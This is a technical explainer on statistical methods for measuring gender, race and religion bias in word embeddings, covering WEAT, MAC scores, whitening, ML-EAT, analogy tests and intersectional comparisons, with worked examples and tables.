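Even if stereotypes are closer than control words, the gap could be due to chance. WEAT's permutation test is meant to check for this, but Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak argue that it exaggerates certainty because it works on averages. You can't tell from an average how many values went into it. Ten out of 20 and two out of four are both a half, but the first is stronger evidence. Averages also vary less than the values behind them. If single cosines have a standard deviation of 0.08, averages of eight independent cosines have a standard deviation of 0.08 / √8, or about 0.03. WEAT's effect size divides the gap by the spread of difference scores, which are calculated from such averages, so a small gap can look large.

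The effect size depends on the length of the attribute lists as well as the gap between the groups. Suppose the average difference scores of two groups are 0.03 apart, and individual cosines vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.08. The effect size would be about 0.7 with eight words in each attribute list and about 1.1 with 25.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak tested the argument with a simulation in which there was no bias to find:

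1. Take 16 identity words in two groups of eight, and two attribute lists of eight words each. This gives 256 pairs.
2. Draw a random cosine for each pair from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.08, which is roughly the spread they had observed for neutral words.
3. Calculate the WEAT effect size.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times, and count the runs with an effect size at least as extreme as 1.27.

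The 1.27 comes from an earlier random sample of 16 words. They had split the words into two groups in every possible way and deliberately picked an unusual split, which had a p-value of 0.0086. They report that about 38% of the 10,000 runs gave an effect size at least as extreme, and conclude that 1.27 is not strong evidence of bias.

The 38% is almost certainly a mistake. Schröder and colleagues proved that the effect size always lies between −2 and 2, but the scale on the chart of the 10,000 runs reaches 5. The simulation also recorded the test statistic, which is the sum of the difference scores in one group minus the sum in the other, and only about 1% of runs had one as extreme as the example's. The effect size is this statistic divided by eight times the standard deviation of the difference scores, so a similar share of runs should have an effect size as extreme as the example's. Under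 the model described, effect sizes have a standard deviation of about 0.5, and fewer than 1% of runs should go beyond 1.27 in either direction.

With shorter word lists, random cosines would produce an effect size this extreme more often, about 9% of the time with four words in each group and about 37% with two.

The researchers also ran ordinary t-tests on the example's raw cosines. The two groups differed significantly in their closeness to the first attribute list (p = 0.02, 95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.061) but not to the second (p = 0.22). They see this as weaker evidence than the permutation test gave. However, WEAT tests both lists at once. The example's overall gap is 0.049, or about 2.4 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.015. The permutation test on the same statistic gave 0.011, so averaging hardly changed the p-value. But averaging did turn the gap of 0.049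 into an effect size of 1.27, which sounds much bigger.

Averaging also makes sense with a real embedding, because the cosines between "he" and eight attribute words all depend on the vector for "he" and so are not independent pieces of evidence. A test that treated them as independent could be more overconfident than WEAT's.

WEAT's test exaggerates certainty in another way. It shuffles the identity words but always keeps the same attribute words, so its p-value doesn't measure whether the result would hold for other attribute words. Picking the most striking result also exaggerates certainty. Of the 12,870 possible splits in the example, about 110 would have had a p-value as low as that of the chosen split.

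### Rotating one set of words

Another way to get a chance baseline is to keep each set of words intact and randomise only how the two sets line up. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) does this for groups of names and lists of words. It scores each pairing by subtracting an overall average from the group's average vector and from the list's, then taking the dot product of the two results. It then applies 10,000 random rotations to the name vectors, rotating them all together each time and leaving the other words fixed. The p-value depends on how often a random rotation scores as high as the real arrangement.

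A rotation doesn't change the angles between the name vectors, so similar names stay similar and the test doesn't wrongly treat every cosine as independent. The program tests hundreds of pairings, and some would look significant by chance. It therefore also applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results.

In an embedding with 300 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of only about 0.06, so even a small cosine can look significant. If most words in the embedding point partly in the same direction, almost any two lists would look significantly related unless the program first subtracted the averages to remove that shared direction.

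### Estimating the distances with a Bayesian model

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak prefer to estimate the distances themselves, with their uncertainty, instead of computing a single score. Their model has two levels. For each identity word, it estimates four average distances, one for each type of pair, and assumes that individual distances follow a bell curve around those averages. The averages for different identity words in turn vary around an overall average for each type. "Mosque" has only four associated words, so the model pulls its estimate partway towards the overall average, because those four distances may be unusual.

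The model is Bayesian, so it starts with a range of plausible values and narrows it using the data. The overall averages start at around 1, with a standard deviation of 0.3. For each average, the researchers report the narrowest interval that contains 89% of the probability.

The intervals are often wide, and the researchers conclude that lists of the usual length rarely give a strong reason to claim systematic bias. For religion in the Reddit embedding, about 90% of the actual distances fell within the model's 89% prediction ranges, so the model describes the spread well. Those ranges are also wide, so knowing a pair's type doesn't help much in predicting its distance.

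The model's results still call for caution, because its intervals for the overall averages are probably too narrow. The religion data contain 55 "associated" distances and 110 "different" ones, but these come from only 11 attribute words. If the vector for "hairy" is far from most words, all 15 of its distances will be larger, and the model treats them as separate observations.

The comparison of types could also miss real differences. The researchers checked whether the intervals overlap, which they admit is crude. An interval for the difference itself is better. For two independent estimates with equally wide intervals, the gap must be about 1.4 times as large to separate the intervals as it must be for the interval for the difference to exclude zero. If a single number is necessary, the researchers recommend the average difference between associated and human words, reported with its uncertainty.

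They also applied the model to the WEAT lists that pair flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones. The associated words were somewhat closer, but they differed very little from the neutral words. This association is one of the most reliable in psychological tests on people, and WEAT detects it easily in both GloVe and word2vec vectors. If the model barely detects it, it could also miss a social stereotype. A wide interval means that the data can't settle the question, not that the embedding is unbiased.

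### Why 1 is not a universal zero point

In most embeddings, the vectors of random words tend to point in similar directions (anisotropy), which raises cosines and lowers MAC scores. Ono and colleagues measured this in seven models by averaging the cosines among 2,000 random vectors from each. Since MAC is 1 minus an average cosine, subtracting their averages from 1 gives the approximate MAC score of random words.

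| Model | Average cosine of random vectors | MAC of random words |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec (Google News) | 0.059 | 0.94 |
| GloVe | 0.192 | 0.81 |
| SimCSE-BERT | 0.386 | 0.61 |
| SimCSE-RoBERTa | 0.475 | 0.53 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.18 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 0.003 |

RoBERTa is a variant of BERT, GPT-2 is a text-generating model from 2019, and the SimCSE models had extra training that spreads their vectors out.

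A MAC score nearer 1 does not reliably mean less bias, because GPT-2's scores are far from 1 for every topic, even hamburgers. The problem also affects static embeddings. Manzini and colleagues' score for race was 0.892. In the Google News vectors, that score would mean the stereotypes were closer to the identity words than random words are, but in these GloVe vectors it would mean they were further away. MAC scores from different embeddings are therefore comparable only if each comes with its own baseline.

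The baseline also depends on how the tester picks the random words. Zhang and colleagues reported an average of 0.13 for the same Google News vectors, which is more than twice the figure in the table and would give a MAC score of 0.87. Random words should be about as common as the attribute words they replace.

WEAT is less exposed to this problem because it uses differences between cosines, so raising every cosine by 0.2 wouldn't change its scores. But anisotropy doesn't raise every cosine equally. A few directions in which the vectors vary a lot can dominate the cosine. If one list of words extends further along those directions than another, the effect size may be too large, too small or even have the wrong sign.

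### Whitening

Ono and colleagues correct for anisotropy with whitening, which rescales an embedding so that its vectors vary equally in every direction. It has four steps:

1. Take up to 100,000 vectors as a reference sample, and compute their average and how much they vary in each direction. The sample here comes from Wikipedia text.
2. Subtract the average from every word vector.
3. Divide each direction by its standard deviation. A direction with a standard deviation of 2 shrinks to half its size, and one with 0.5 doubles.
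4. Run the bias test on the new vectors.

Many transformations would equalise the variation. The researchers use ZCA, which changes the original vectors as little as possible on average. After whitening, the average cosine of random vectors was 0.04 or lower in all seven models, so random words would have a MAC score of at least 0.96.

The researchers checked whether the new cosines were better by comparing them with people's ratings of how related pairs of words are. On one set of 353 word pairs, the rank correlation with the ratings rose from 0.26 to 0.62 for GPT-2 and from 0.48 to 0.59 for GloVe. It fell slightly, from 0.69 to 0.66, for word2vec, which had little anisotropy to remove.

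They then ran the ten standard WEAT tests on all seven models, before and after whitening. Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance, 10 gained it, and 48 kept the same status. The next table gives some of the larger changes and one result that hardly changed.

| Model | Test | Effect size before | Effect size after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | instruments and weapons, pleasant and unpleasant | −0.87 | 1.05* |
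| GPT-2 | mental and physical illness, temporary and permanent | −0.01 | 1.55* |
| GloVe | White and Black names, pleasant and unpleasant | 0.95* | 0.24 |
| word2vec | mathematics and arts, male and female | 0.97* | 0.09 |
| word2vec | male and female names, career and family | 1.89* | 1.81* |
| SimCSE-RoBERTa | instruments and weapons, pleasant and unpleasant | 1.47* | 0.15 |

An asterisk means that the result was significant (p < 0.05).

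The GPT-2 results support whitening. People find musical instruments more pleasant than weapons, and GPT-2's original vectors showed the opposite association. By the same standard, the SimCSE-RoBERTa result is evidence against whitening, because whitening removed the association. Three of word2vec's significant results about race and gender also lost significance after whitening, although that model had the least anisotropy. The original scores may have been too high, as the researchers suggest, or whitening may have weakened real associations by giving minor directions as much weight as major ones. The ratings of word pairs can't be used to decide between these explanations for word2vec, because they barely changed.

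Counting changes in significance is also a rough measure. One SimCSE-BERT result counts as a change although it fell only from 0.50 to 0.32. GPT-2's score for mathematics and arts went from −0.58 to 0.69 but doesn't count, because neither value was significant. The tests also overlap, since two of the three race tests use the same names, and eight of the 12 results that lost significance are about race.

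Ono and colleagues did not test how much the results depend on the reference text or on a small constant they add to keep the calculation stable. They recommend publishing the original and whitened scores side by side. They say whitening works with any cosine-based measure, which would include MAC, but they tested it only with WEAT.

### Looking beneath the effect size

A simpler precaution is to publish the averages that the effect size combines. Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024), in *ML-EAT*, propose a test with three levels of detail:

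- Level 1 is the usual WEAT effect size.
- Level 2 takes one identity group at a time and tests whether it is closer to one attribute list than to the other.
- Level 3 gives the average cosine and standard deviation for each pairing of a group with a list.

The permutation test at level 2 shuffles the attribute words, which WEAT's own test never does.

The next table gives some of their results for GloVe vectors trained on a much larger text than the ones Ono and colleagues used. The four middle columns give average cosines, in the order the first column names the groups and lists. The last column gives the MAC score for the same words, which is 1 minus the average of those four values.

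| Groups and lists | Effect size | Group 1, list 1 | Group 1, list 2 | Group 2, list 1 | Group 2, list 2 | MAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flowers and insects; pleasant and unpleasant | 1.50 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.91 |
| young and old people's names; pleasant and unpleasant | 1.21 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| White and Black names; pleasant and unpleasant | 1.40 | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
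| mathematics and arts; male and female | 1.05 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.84 |

All four effect sizes are large and significant, but they come from different patterns. Flowers are closer to pleasant words and insects to unpleasant ones, as most readers would assume. Old people's names are also closer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones, but less so than young people's names. For mathematics and arts, the effect size of 1.05 comes from differences of about 0.01. None of the social tests has the pattern readers would expect from the effect size, with each group significantly closer to a different list.

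The Black names have cosines of almost 0 with both lists. Wolfe and colleagues think this is because these names rarely appear in the training text. If so, the score reflects how often people write about the group as well as what they write. MAC makes the problem worse by giving these names the highest score in the table, so they appear to show the least bias, even less than flowers and insects.

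Level 2 can also change the interpretation of a historical trend. In vectors trained on books from each decade, the effect size for mathematics and arts fell to 0.07 around 1960 and rose to 1.25 in the 1990s. The separate effects in the 1990s differ from the 1920s pattern, even though the rise looks like a return to it. The arts had a significant association with women in the 1920s, but in the 1990s the effects were 0.38 for mathematics and −0.18 for arts, and neither was significant. The rise may still be real, since two small effects in opposite directions can add up to a significant difference.

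Level 3 of ML-EAT can also reveal anisotropy. Every average cosine was between 0.97 and 0.99 in the smallest GPT-2 model, but the averages ranged from 0.18 to 0.49 in the largest, so one model's baseline can't be used for another, even within the same family. ML-EAT doesn't correct for anisotropy, but a tester who sees four averages of 0.99 will know not to trust the effect size.

### A checklist for one score

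Before calling a MAC score or an effect size evidence of bias, a tester should:

1. **Score control words.** Use the same identity words and the same embedding, with harmless words that resemble the attribute words, such as other job titles for jobs. Report the gap between the two scores.
2. **Score random lists.** Draw perhaps 1,000 sets of random words with the same list lengths and similar word frequencies, and report how many score as low as the real lists.
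3. **Plot the cosines for each identity word.** A plot will show whether one word, such as "muslim", produces most of the gap, and whether all the cosines are close to 1.
4. **Give an interval for the gap.** Resample both the identity words and the attribute words, recalculate the gap each time, and report the range that contains 95% of the results. With only three or four words in a list, even this range is rough.
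5. **Compare several training runs.** A downloaded embedding is a single run. If the text is available, train the embedding again with different random starting values and check that the gap remains.
6. **Report every test.** Include the tests that found nothing, and correct the p-values for the number of tests.

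## What to do when the two measures disagree

An analogy test and a MAC score can give opposite results for the same embedding, even if the tester ran both correctly. This is mainly because MAC adds up a word's closeness to each group, while an analogy subtracts its closeness to one group from its closeness to the other.

### Sums and differences

Take "he" and "she" as the only identity words, and scale every vector to length 1. MAC then becomes

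MAC = 1 − ½ (he + she) · ā

where ā is the average vector of the attribute words. The difference score of a job such as "engineer" is

engineer · (he − she)

MAC uses the sum of the two identity vectors, and the difference score uses their difference. These two directions are at right angles:

(he + she) · (he − she) = he · he − she · she = 1 − 1 = 0

The difference score and MAC can each change without affecting the other. If the cosine of "engineer" with "he" rises by 0.1 and its cosine with "she" falls by 0.1, the difference score rises by 0.2 and MAC stays the same. If both cosines rise by 0.1, MAC falls and the difference score stays the same.

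Analogies also use the difference. For "he is to engineer as she is to ...", the 3CosAdd score of a candidate word d is

d · engineer + d · (she − he)

The first term is the candidate's similarity to the given word, and the second is how much more similar the candidate is to "she" than to "he". The sum he + she doesn't appear, so this analogy can't detect closeness that both groups share. MAC can detect that closeness but not a gap between the groups.

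With longer word lists, each group's average vector replaces "he" or "she". If the two average vectors differ in length, their sum and difference are no longer exactly at right angles. But MAC still depends only on the sum, as long as both groups have the same number of words.

### Three invented embeddings

Suppose three embeddings, called spaces A, B and C, contain only the words "he", "she", "engineer" and "nurse". In all three, "engineer" and "nurse" have a cosine of 0.5, and "he" and "she" have a cosine of 0.77, the figure Zhang and colleagues found for "man" and "woman". Only the cosines between the pronouns and the job words differ.

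| | Space A | Space B | Space C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "he" with "engineer", "she" with "nurse" | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| "she" with "engineer", "he" with "nurse" | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| MAC | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Difference score for "engineer" | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3CosAdd score of "nurse" | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 3CosAdd score of "engineer" | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Answer, input words excluded | nurse | nurse | nurse |
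| Answer, input words allowed | engineer | engineer | engineer |

Spaces A and C contain the same stereotype, but in C the jobs are further from both pronouns. Space B has no stereotype. MAC doesn't distinguish A from B, and it gives C the score that is supposed to mean no bias. The difference score correctly separates B from the other two.

The analogy gives the same answer in all three spaces. That answer is "nurse" if the program excludes the input words, because no other word is left, and "engineer" if it allows them, because the cosine of "engineer" with itself is 1. Bolukbasi and colleagues' pair score does better because it compares he − she with engineer − nurse and has no similarity term. The score is 0.59 in A and C and 0 in B.

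A larger vocabulary can make the 3CosAdd answer more informative, but not reliably. If we add "technician", which is equally close to "he" and "she" and has a cosine of 0.6 with "engineer", it scores 0.6 in every space. The program then correctly answers "nurse" in A and C and "technician" in B. But if the cosine between "technician" and "engineer" were 0.75, "technician" would score highest in every space, and the answer would no longer reveal the stereotype. A word that leans toward "she" outscores a neutral word only if its leaning is larger than the neutral word's lead in similarity to "engineer", so the result depends on which other words happen to be near "engineer".

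The tester can remove the similarity term by running the query in both directions and subtracting one score from the other. In "she is to engineer as he is to ...", the second term changes sign, so "nurse" scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 in A and C, and 0.5 in B. Subtracting this from the original score leaves 0.4 in A and C and 0 in B, which is twice the leaning of "nurse" towards "she". The corrected score is therefore a difference score, which is simpler to compute directly.

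### The disagreement in the Reddit study

The analogies that Manzini and colleagues printed all concern race or religion. Yet their MAC scores for race (0.892) and religion (0.859) were much nearer 1 than their score for gender (0.623). If values nearer 1 mean less bias, the embedding was less biased on race and religion, where its analogies looked striking, than on gender.

The two measures disagree partly because the published analogies were selected. Manzini and colleagues call the six in their table a small subset, and they print no gender analogies for comparison. Their choice of words also suggests that they started from stereotypes they had already listed. In the second version of the paper, which Nissim and colleagues reproduce, all six answers are on the MAC list for the relevant group, such as "criminal" for Black people and "terrorist" for Muslims. In the third version, all six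 given words are on those lists, such as "greedy" and "uneducated", and none of the answers is. An open search would be unlikely to produce either pattern by chance. Some of the reported answers also ranked far down the program's results, so these examples can't show that race and religion have more bias than gender.

Differences between the word lists probably explain much of the gap in MAC. The gender test compares job words only with words for people, whereas the identity words for race and religion also include continents, buildings and books. "Africa" and "musician" have less in common than "uncle" and "lawyer" do, whatever the stereotypes in the text. Someone could test this explanation by scoring the same 25 jobs against the religious words for people, such as "rabbi", "priest" and "muslim". If the MAC score fell from 0.859 to around 0.6, the choice of words would account for most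 of the gap.

Pooling the groups also hides individual stereotypes about one race or religion, such as those for "muslim", but there is little sign that it hides a general pattern. Of the 15 religion distances that Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak print, the five that link an identity word to a stereotype of its own group average 0.83, and the other ten average 0.95. However, the two sets contain different words, and the full lists showed no clear difference. For some identity words, the stereotypes of other groups were slightly closer.

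The lack of a baseline also distorts the ranking. In the Reddit vectors, race differed clearly from the control words even though its MAC score was nearest 1, while religion showed no clear difference. Gender's score was low even compared with control words, so the missing baseline doesn't explain it.

The two results don't contradict each other, because neither is a fair ranking of gender, race and religion. A fair ranking would need to use comparable attribute words for all three and measure differences between groups.

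### Studies that used both kinds of measure

Few published studies have used both a cosine measure and an analogy measure on the same vectors, and most of those used them to judge debiasing. Dev and Phillips (2019) proposed one test of each kind in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*. Both tests use a list of gendered pairs, such as "he–she", and a list of professions.

The Embedding Coherence Test (ECT) has three steps:

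1. Average the vectors of the male words, and separately those of the female words.
2. Rank the professions by their cosine with each average.
3. Compute the rank correlation between the two rankings.

An ECT score of 1 means that the professions are in the same order for both genders, so ECT can miss a bias that affects every profession equally. If all of them were 0.1 closer to the female words, the order would be the same and the score would still be 1.

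ECT also depends on how much the professions differ in their closeness to both genders together. If the two sets of cosines have the same spread, an ordinary correlation r between them satisfies

variance of the differences / variance of the sums = (1 − r) / (1 + r)

For a correlation of 0.8, this variance ratio is 0.11, so the standard deviation of the differences is still a third of that of the sums. An embedding can therefore have a fairly high ECT score and still show clear gender leanings.

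The Embedding Quality Test (EQT) runs an analogy query, such as "man is to doctor as woman is to ...", for each gendered pair and each profession. The score is the share of answers that are plurals or synonyms of the profession according to WordNet, a database of word meanings. A higher score is supposed to mean less bias.

Dev and Phillips ran both tests, as well as WEAT, on GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia. They also trained vectors on an altered version of the text, in which a program replaced each gendered word with its counterpart half the time, so that "he was a doctor" might become "she was a doctor". They made a third set by removing the main gender direction from the original vectors.

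| Vectors | ECT, gendered words | ECT, first names | EQT | WEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.798 | 0.832 | 0.128 | 1.623 |
| Trained on the altered text | 0.983 | 0.714 | 0.131 | 1.164 |
| Gender direction removed | 0.996 | 0.935 | 0.283 | 1.233 |

Altering the text appears to remove almost all the bias when measured by ECT with gendered words, but it barely changes the EQT score and worsens the ECT score with first names. The program swapped words such as "he" and "she" but not names, so it is not surprising that the names kept their associations.

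The low EQT scores mostly reflect word similarity. Even after Dev and Phillips removed the gender direction, only 28% of the answers counted as unbiased. With little gender difference left, the answer is usually the profession's nearest neighbour, which may be neither a plural nor a synonym. The highest realistic score for these vectors is therefore probably far below 1. Dev and Phillips point out that "chair" would count against the embedding as much as "nurse", and that WordNet doesn't treat "psychologist" as a synonym of "psychiatrist". In their original vectors, "man is to footballer as woman is to ..." gives "politician", which EQT also counts as a failure, so a score of 0.128 doesn't mean that 87% of the answers are stereotypes.

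Later studies define the tests differently. *Social-Group-Agnostic Word Embedding Debiasing via the Stereotype Content Model* (2022) counts the profession itself as an unbiased answer, whereas Dev and Phillips describe a list of only plurals and synonyms. If the program is allowed to return input words, this change could raise EQT almost to 1, because the profession would nearly always be the top answer. *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings* reports ECT scores between 0.86 and 1.00 and EQT scores between 0.02 and 0.25. But its ECT compares the rankings before and after debiasing, so an unaltered embedding would score 1 however biased it was. The gap between these ECT and EQT scores is therefore not a disagreement about bias.

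*A General Framework for Implicit and Explicit Debiasing* (Lauscher, Glavaš and colleagues, 2020) proposed another analogy measure, the Bias Analogy Test (BAT), which ranks only the words on the tester's lists. For example, it computes he − she + nurse and checks whether the result is closer to "engineer" than to another stereotypically female job, such as "librarian". This keeps unrelated words out of the ranking, but similarity to "nurse" still affects it. If "librarian" is much closer to "nurse" than "engineer" is, it can rank higher even when "engineer" leans strongly male. The DebIE software (Friedrich, Lauscher and colleagues, 2021) calculates BAT, WEAT and ECT for any static embedding, so a tester can compare them on the same word lists.

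Lauscher, Takieddin and colleagues (2020), in *AraWEAT*, ran these three measures on Arabic vectors, along with a test that sorts words into two clusters. When they used WEAT to compare mathematics and science with the arts, they found no significant gender bias in most of the ready-made embeddings. They still concluded that gender bias was present implicitly, because the clustering could separate the words. But it was separating mathematics or science words from arts words, which differ in topic whether or not the text contains gender stereotypes.

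### MAC, WEAT and analogies for religion

The closest real match to spaces B and C comes from *'Thy algorithm shalt not bear false witness'* (Schlender and Spanakis, 2020), which measured religious bias with both WEAT and MAC. One of the embeddings they tested, ConceptNet Numberbatch, draws on a database of linked concepts as well as text. They also applied hard debiasing, which finds the directions in which the groups' words differ and removes them from neutral words. The table gives some of their results.

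| Vectors | WEAT score | Gap between MAC and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.395 | 0.118 |
| word2vec after hard debiasing | 0.001 | 0.110 |
| GloVe | 0.676 | 0.168 |
| ConceptNet Numberbatch | 0.767 | 0.005 |

ConceptNet Numberbatch resembles space C. Its MAC score is almost exactly 1, yet it has the highest WEAT score of the three original embeddings. Hard debiasing moved word2vec from something like space A to something like space B, removing almost all the difference between the groups but barely changing the overall closeness. Schlender and Spanakis suggest that hard debiasing may have introduced a new bias that only MAC detects. A simpler explanation is that MAC measures what the groups share, so removing the differences between them hardly changes the score.

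They also calculated pair scores for analogies in the original word2vec vectors and listed those above 0.15. For comparison, "cat is to kitten as dog is to puppy" scored 0.38. The list includes 29 stereotyped analogies about religion, such as "Christian is to judgemental as Muslim is to terrorist" at 0.25. In 16 of the 29, each attribute word is on Manzini and colleagues' list for the religion it is paired with. If the researchers scored every combination of the 11 attribute words, chance would produce about four such matches. This suggests that the vectors link particular religions with their own stereotypes, which MAC can't show.

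Schlender and Spanakis don't give the threshold δ or any scores for harmless attribute words, and it is unclear which differences they compared. If they compared Christian − judgemental with Muslim − terrorist, the similarity of "Christian" and "Muslim" would raise every score. "Black is to criminal as Caucasian is to police" scored 0.07, below the 0.26 for "woman is to homemaker as man is to programmer". Race also ranks below gender in the Reddit MAC scores, but the analogy scores come from one analogy each and a different embedding.

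### A guide to the four outcomes

In the next table, an analogy suggests bias if a stereotyped word is the top answer when the program excludes the input words. MAC suggests bias if it is clearly lower for the stereotypes than for control words.

| Analogy | MAC | What it may mean | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| bias | bias | a stereotype, or jobs that are close to both groups and to each other | difference scores for the given word and the answer |
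| bias | no bias | a stereotype without overall closeness, or a selected analogy | the query with the groups swapped, then difference scores |
| no bias | bias | closeness that all groups share, or a stereotype behind a closer neutral word | control words of the same kind, then difference scores |
| no bias | no bias | no association, or lists that miss it | difference scores with other lists, then clusters |

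If both measures suggest bias, their agreement is weak evidence of it until the tester has calculated a difference score. In space B, the analogy gives "nurse" and MAC is 0.70, although neither job leans towards either gender.

If the analogy suggests bias but MAC does not, the tester should first find out how the analogy was chosen. An analogy picked from a list of hundreds is weak evidence, while one the tester wrote down in advance is stronger. Space C shows that an analogy can correctly indicate bias even when MAC is exactly 1.

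If only MAC suggests bias, the next step depends on the claim being tested. Testing whether "terrorist" is closer to "muslim" than to "christian" requires a difference score. If the objection is that "terrorist" is close to any religion, its average cosine with the religion words should be compared with that of similar words, such as "soldier" or "criminal".

A negative result from both measures doesn't rule out bias. With "technician" at 0.75, Space C has a MAC score of 1.00 and a neutral answer to the analogy, but "engineer" still leans male by 0.2. Even difference scores can miss some patterns. *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) found that stereotypically female words such as "receptionist" and "hairdresser" still grouped together after debiasing had removed the gender direction. It concludes that this direction can measure a word's gender association but doesn't determine it, and that a classifier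 could still pick up the remaining cues.

Schröder and colleagues object that such groups may simply reflect types of occupation that happen to match gender stereotypes. The debiasing may also have left some of the original associations in place. A tester could reduce the first problem by clustering jobs from one field, such as "nurse", "midwife", "surgeon" and "paramedic", and checking whether they still split by gender stereotype.

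When the measures disagree about two groups, researchers should rely on the difference score, calculated with many identity words and compared with neutral words. They should rely on a word-by-word table of cosines when there are three or more groups, when a claim concerns one word, or when a few words may be producing the average. For the "engineer" and "nurse" example, the table needs only four cosines. Readers can average them to get MAC or subtract them to get the difference scores, so publishing the table avoids a dispute about which summary to trust.

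### What analogies are still good for

Analogies are still useful for finding associations that nobody thought to put on a list. A tester can run a query in both directions, subtract the two scores for every word, and look at the words with the largest differences. Some of these words may point to an unexpected stereotype, which the tester should then check with new words or in vectors trained on different text.

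Analogies also still suit questions with a known answer, such as "he is to actor as she is to ...". Dev and Phillips used a standard set of these questions to check whether altering the vectors had damaged ordinary word relationships. A single analogy can also illustrate a stereotype for readers new to word vectors, as long as the difference scores for its words appear beside it.

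## Measuring bias when the lists for gender, race and religion share no words

Most published bias tests treat gender, race and religion separately, each with its own word lists. This makes scores hard to compare across the three. It also leaves out intersectional bias, which concerns people in two or more groups at once, such as Black women or Muslim men, and includes associations that none of those groups has alone.

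### How little the lists overlap

Across gender, race and religion, the lists that Manzini and colleagues used contain 38 identity words and 51 attribute entries, as Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak print them.

| Dimensions | Shared identity words | Shared attribute words |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and race | none | manager, executive, doctor |
| Gender and religion | none | none |
| Race and religion | none | none |

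All three shared words are stereotypes of men in the gender lists. In the race lists, "manager" and "executive" are stereotypes of white people and "doctor" of Asian people. None of the 13 jobs stereotyped as women's appears in the race or religion lists.

With so few shared words, the MAC scores for gender, race and religion can't be ranked. To make them more comparable, a tester could give all three dimensions the same attribute words, such as the 48 different words in the combined lists. With a shared average attribute vector ā, the gap between two scores becomes

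MAC for gender − MAC for religion = (t̄ for religion − t̄ for gender) · ā

where t̄ is the average vector of a dimension's identity words. This removes the differences between the attribute lists but not those between the identity lists, so a fair comparison also needs identity words of the same kind, such as words for people only.

### What separate scores leave out

Two genders, three races and three religions make 18 combinations, and the lists have no identity words for any of these combinations. "Imam" usually refers to a man, so the religion score may reflect Muslim men slightly more than Muslim women, but nobody can use the score to measure the two groups separately.

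Averaging the gender and race scores doesn't measure bias against Black women. The average of 0.623 for gender and 0.892 for race is about 0.76, but it combines distances such as "aunt" to "nurse" and "africa" to "musician", none of which involves a word for Black women.

The next table shows why the missing information can't be recovered from separate scores. It lists invented cosines between "aggressive" and four equal-sized groups of first names. The race gap is the average for Black names minus the average for white names, and the gender gap is the average for women's names minus the average for men's.

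| Pattern | Black women | Black men | White women | White men | MAC | Race gap | Gender gap | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leaning | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Race and gender add up | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Black women only | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Gaps cancel out | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

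The second and third rows have the same MAC, race gap and gender gap, although only the third has an association specific to Black women. In the last row, separate tests for race and gender would find nothing at all. The last column does distinguish the patterns. Statisticians call this difference between two differences an interaction:

interaction = (Black women − Black men) − (white women − white men)

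Measuring the interaction takes more data than measuring the gaps. If the four averages have independent random errors of the same size, the interaction's error is twice that of the race gap, so measuring it as precisely as the race gap takes about four times as many names.

A single analogy has the same limit as a separate score. "Man is to doctor as woman is to ..." moves along the gender difference and leaves race out. None of Manzini and colleagues' printed analogies varies two dimensions at once. Combining two dimensions in one query doesn't solve the problem, because

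(black + woman) − (white + man) = (black − white) + (woman − man)

In the analogy "white man is to manager as Black woman is to ...", each candidate word is scored on its similarity to "manager", its racial leaning and its gender leaning, so "secretary" could score highest because of its gender leaning alone.

### Adding or joining two word vectors

Kocadag, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings*, built vectors for more than 1,600 combinations of a gender word and a race word. They combined the two words' vectors in two ways, by adding them and by joining them end to end. For example, adding [1, 2] and [3, 4] gives [4, 6], and joining them gives [1, 2, 3, 4].

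Neither method can reveal an association that belongs only to the combination. Let g be the gender word, r the race word and a an attribute word, all with vectors of length 1. The dot product of g + r with a is the sum of two cosines, and the squared length of g + r is 2 + 2 × cos(g, r). So

cos(g + r, a) = [cos(g, a) + cos(r, a)] / √(2 + 2 × cos(g, r))

A joined vector has twice as many numbers as an ordinary one, so the tester has to repeat the attribute vector before taking a cosine. The result is the plain average:

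cos([g, r], [a, a]) = [cos(g, a) + cos(r, a)] / 2

Suppose "woman" has a cosine of 0.1 with an attribute word, "black" has 0.2, and the two identity words have a cosine of 0.3 with each other. The added vector then has a cosine of 0.19 with the attribute word, and the joined vector has 0.15. Both results depend only on the vectors for the separate words. The interaction is always 0 with joined vectors, and it can differ from 0 with added vectors only because some pairs of identity words are closer to each other than others, which has nothing to do with what people write about Black women.

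If the tester doesn't scale the vectors to length 1, longer vectors also count for more, so a frequent word such as "woman" could outweigh a rarer word for a racial group.

Kocadag and colleagues altered the vectors of their compounds to reduce bias, then tested whether rankings and analogies held up afterward. They did not measure how stereotyped the compounds were. There were too many compounds to write contrasting pairs by hand, so they paired them at random and repeated the procedure three times. A random pair may not contrast Black women with white women, or any two groups a tester would want to compare. Kocadag and colleagues also note that researchers have not agreed on a measure of intersectional bias for static embeddings.

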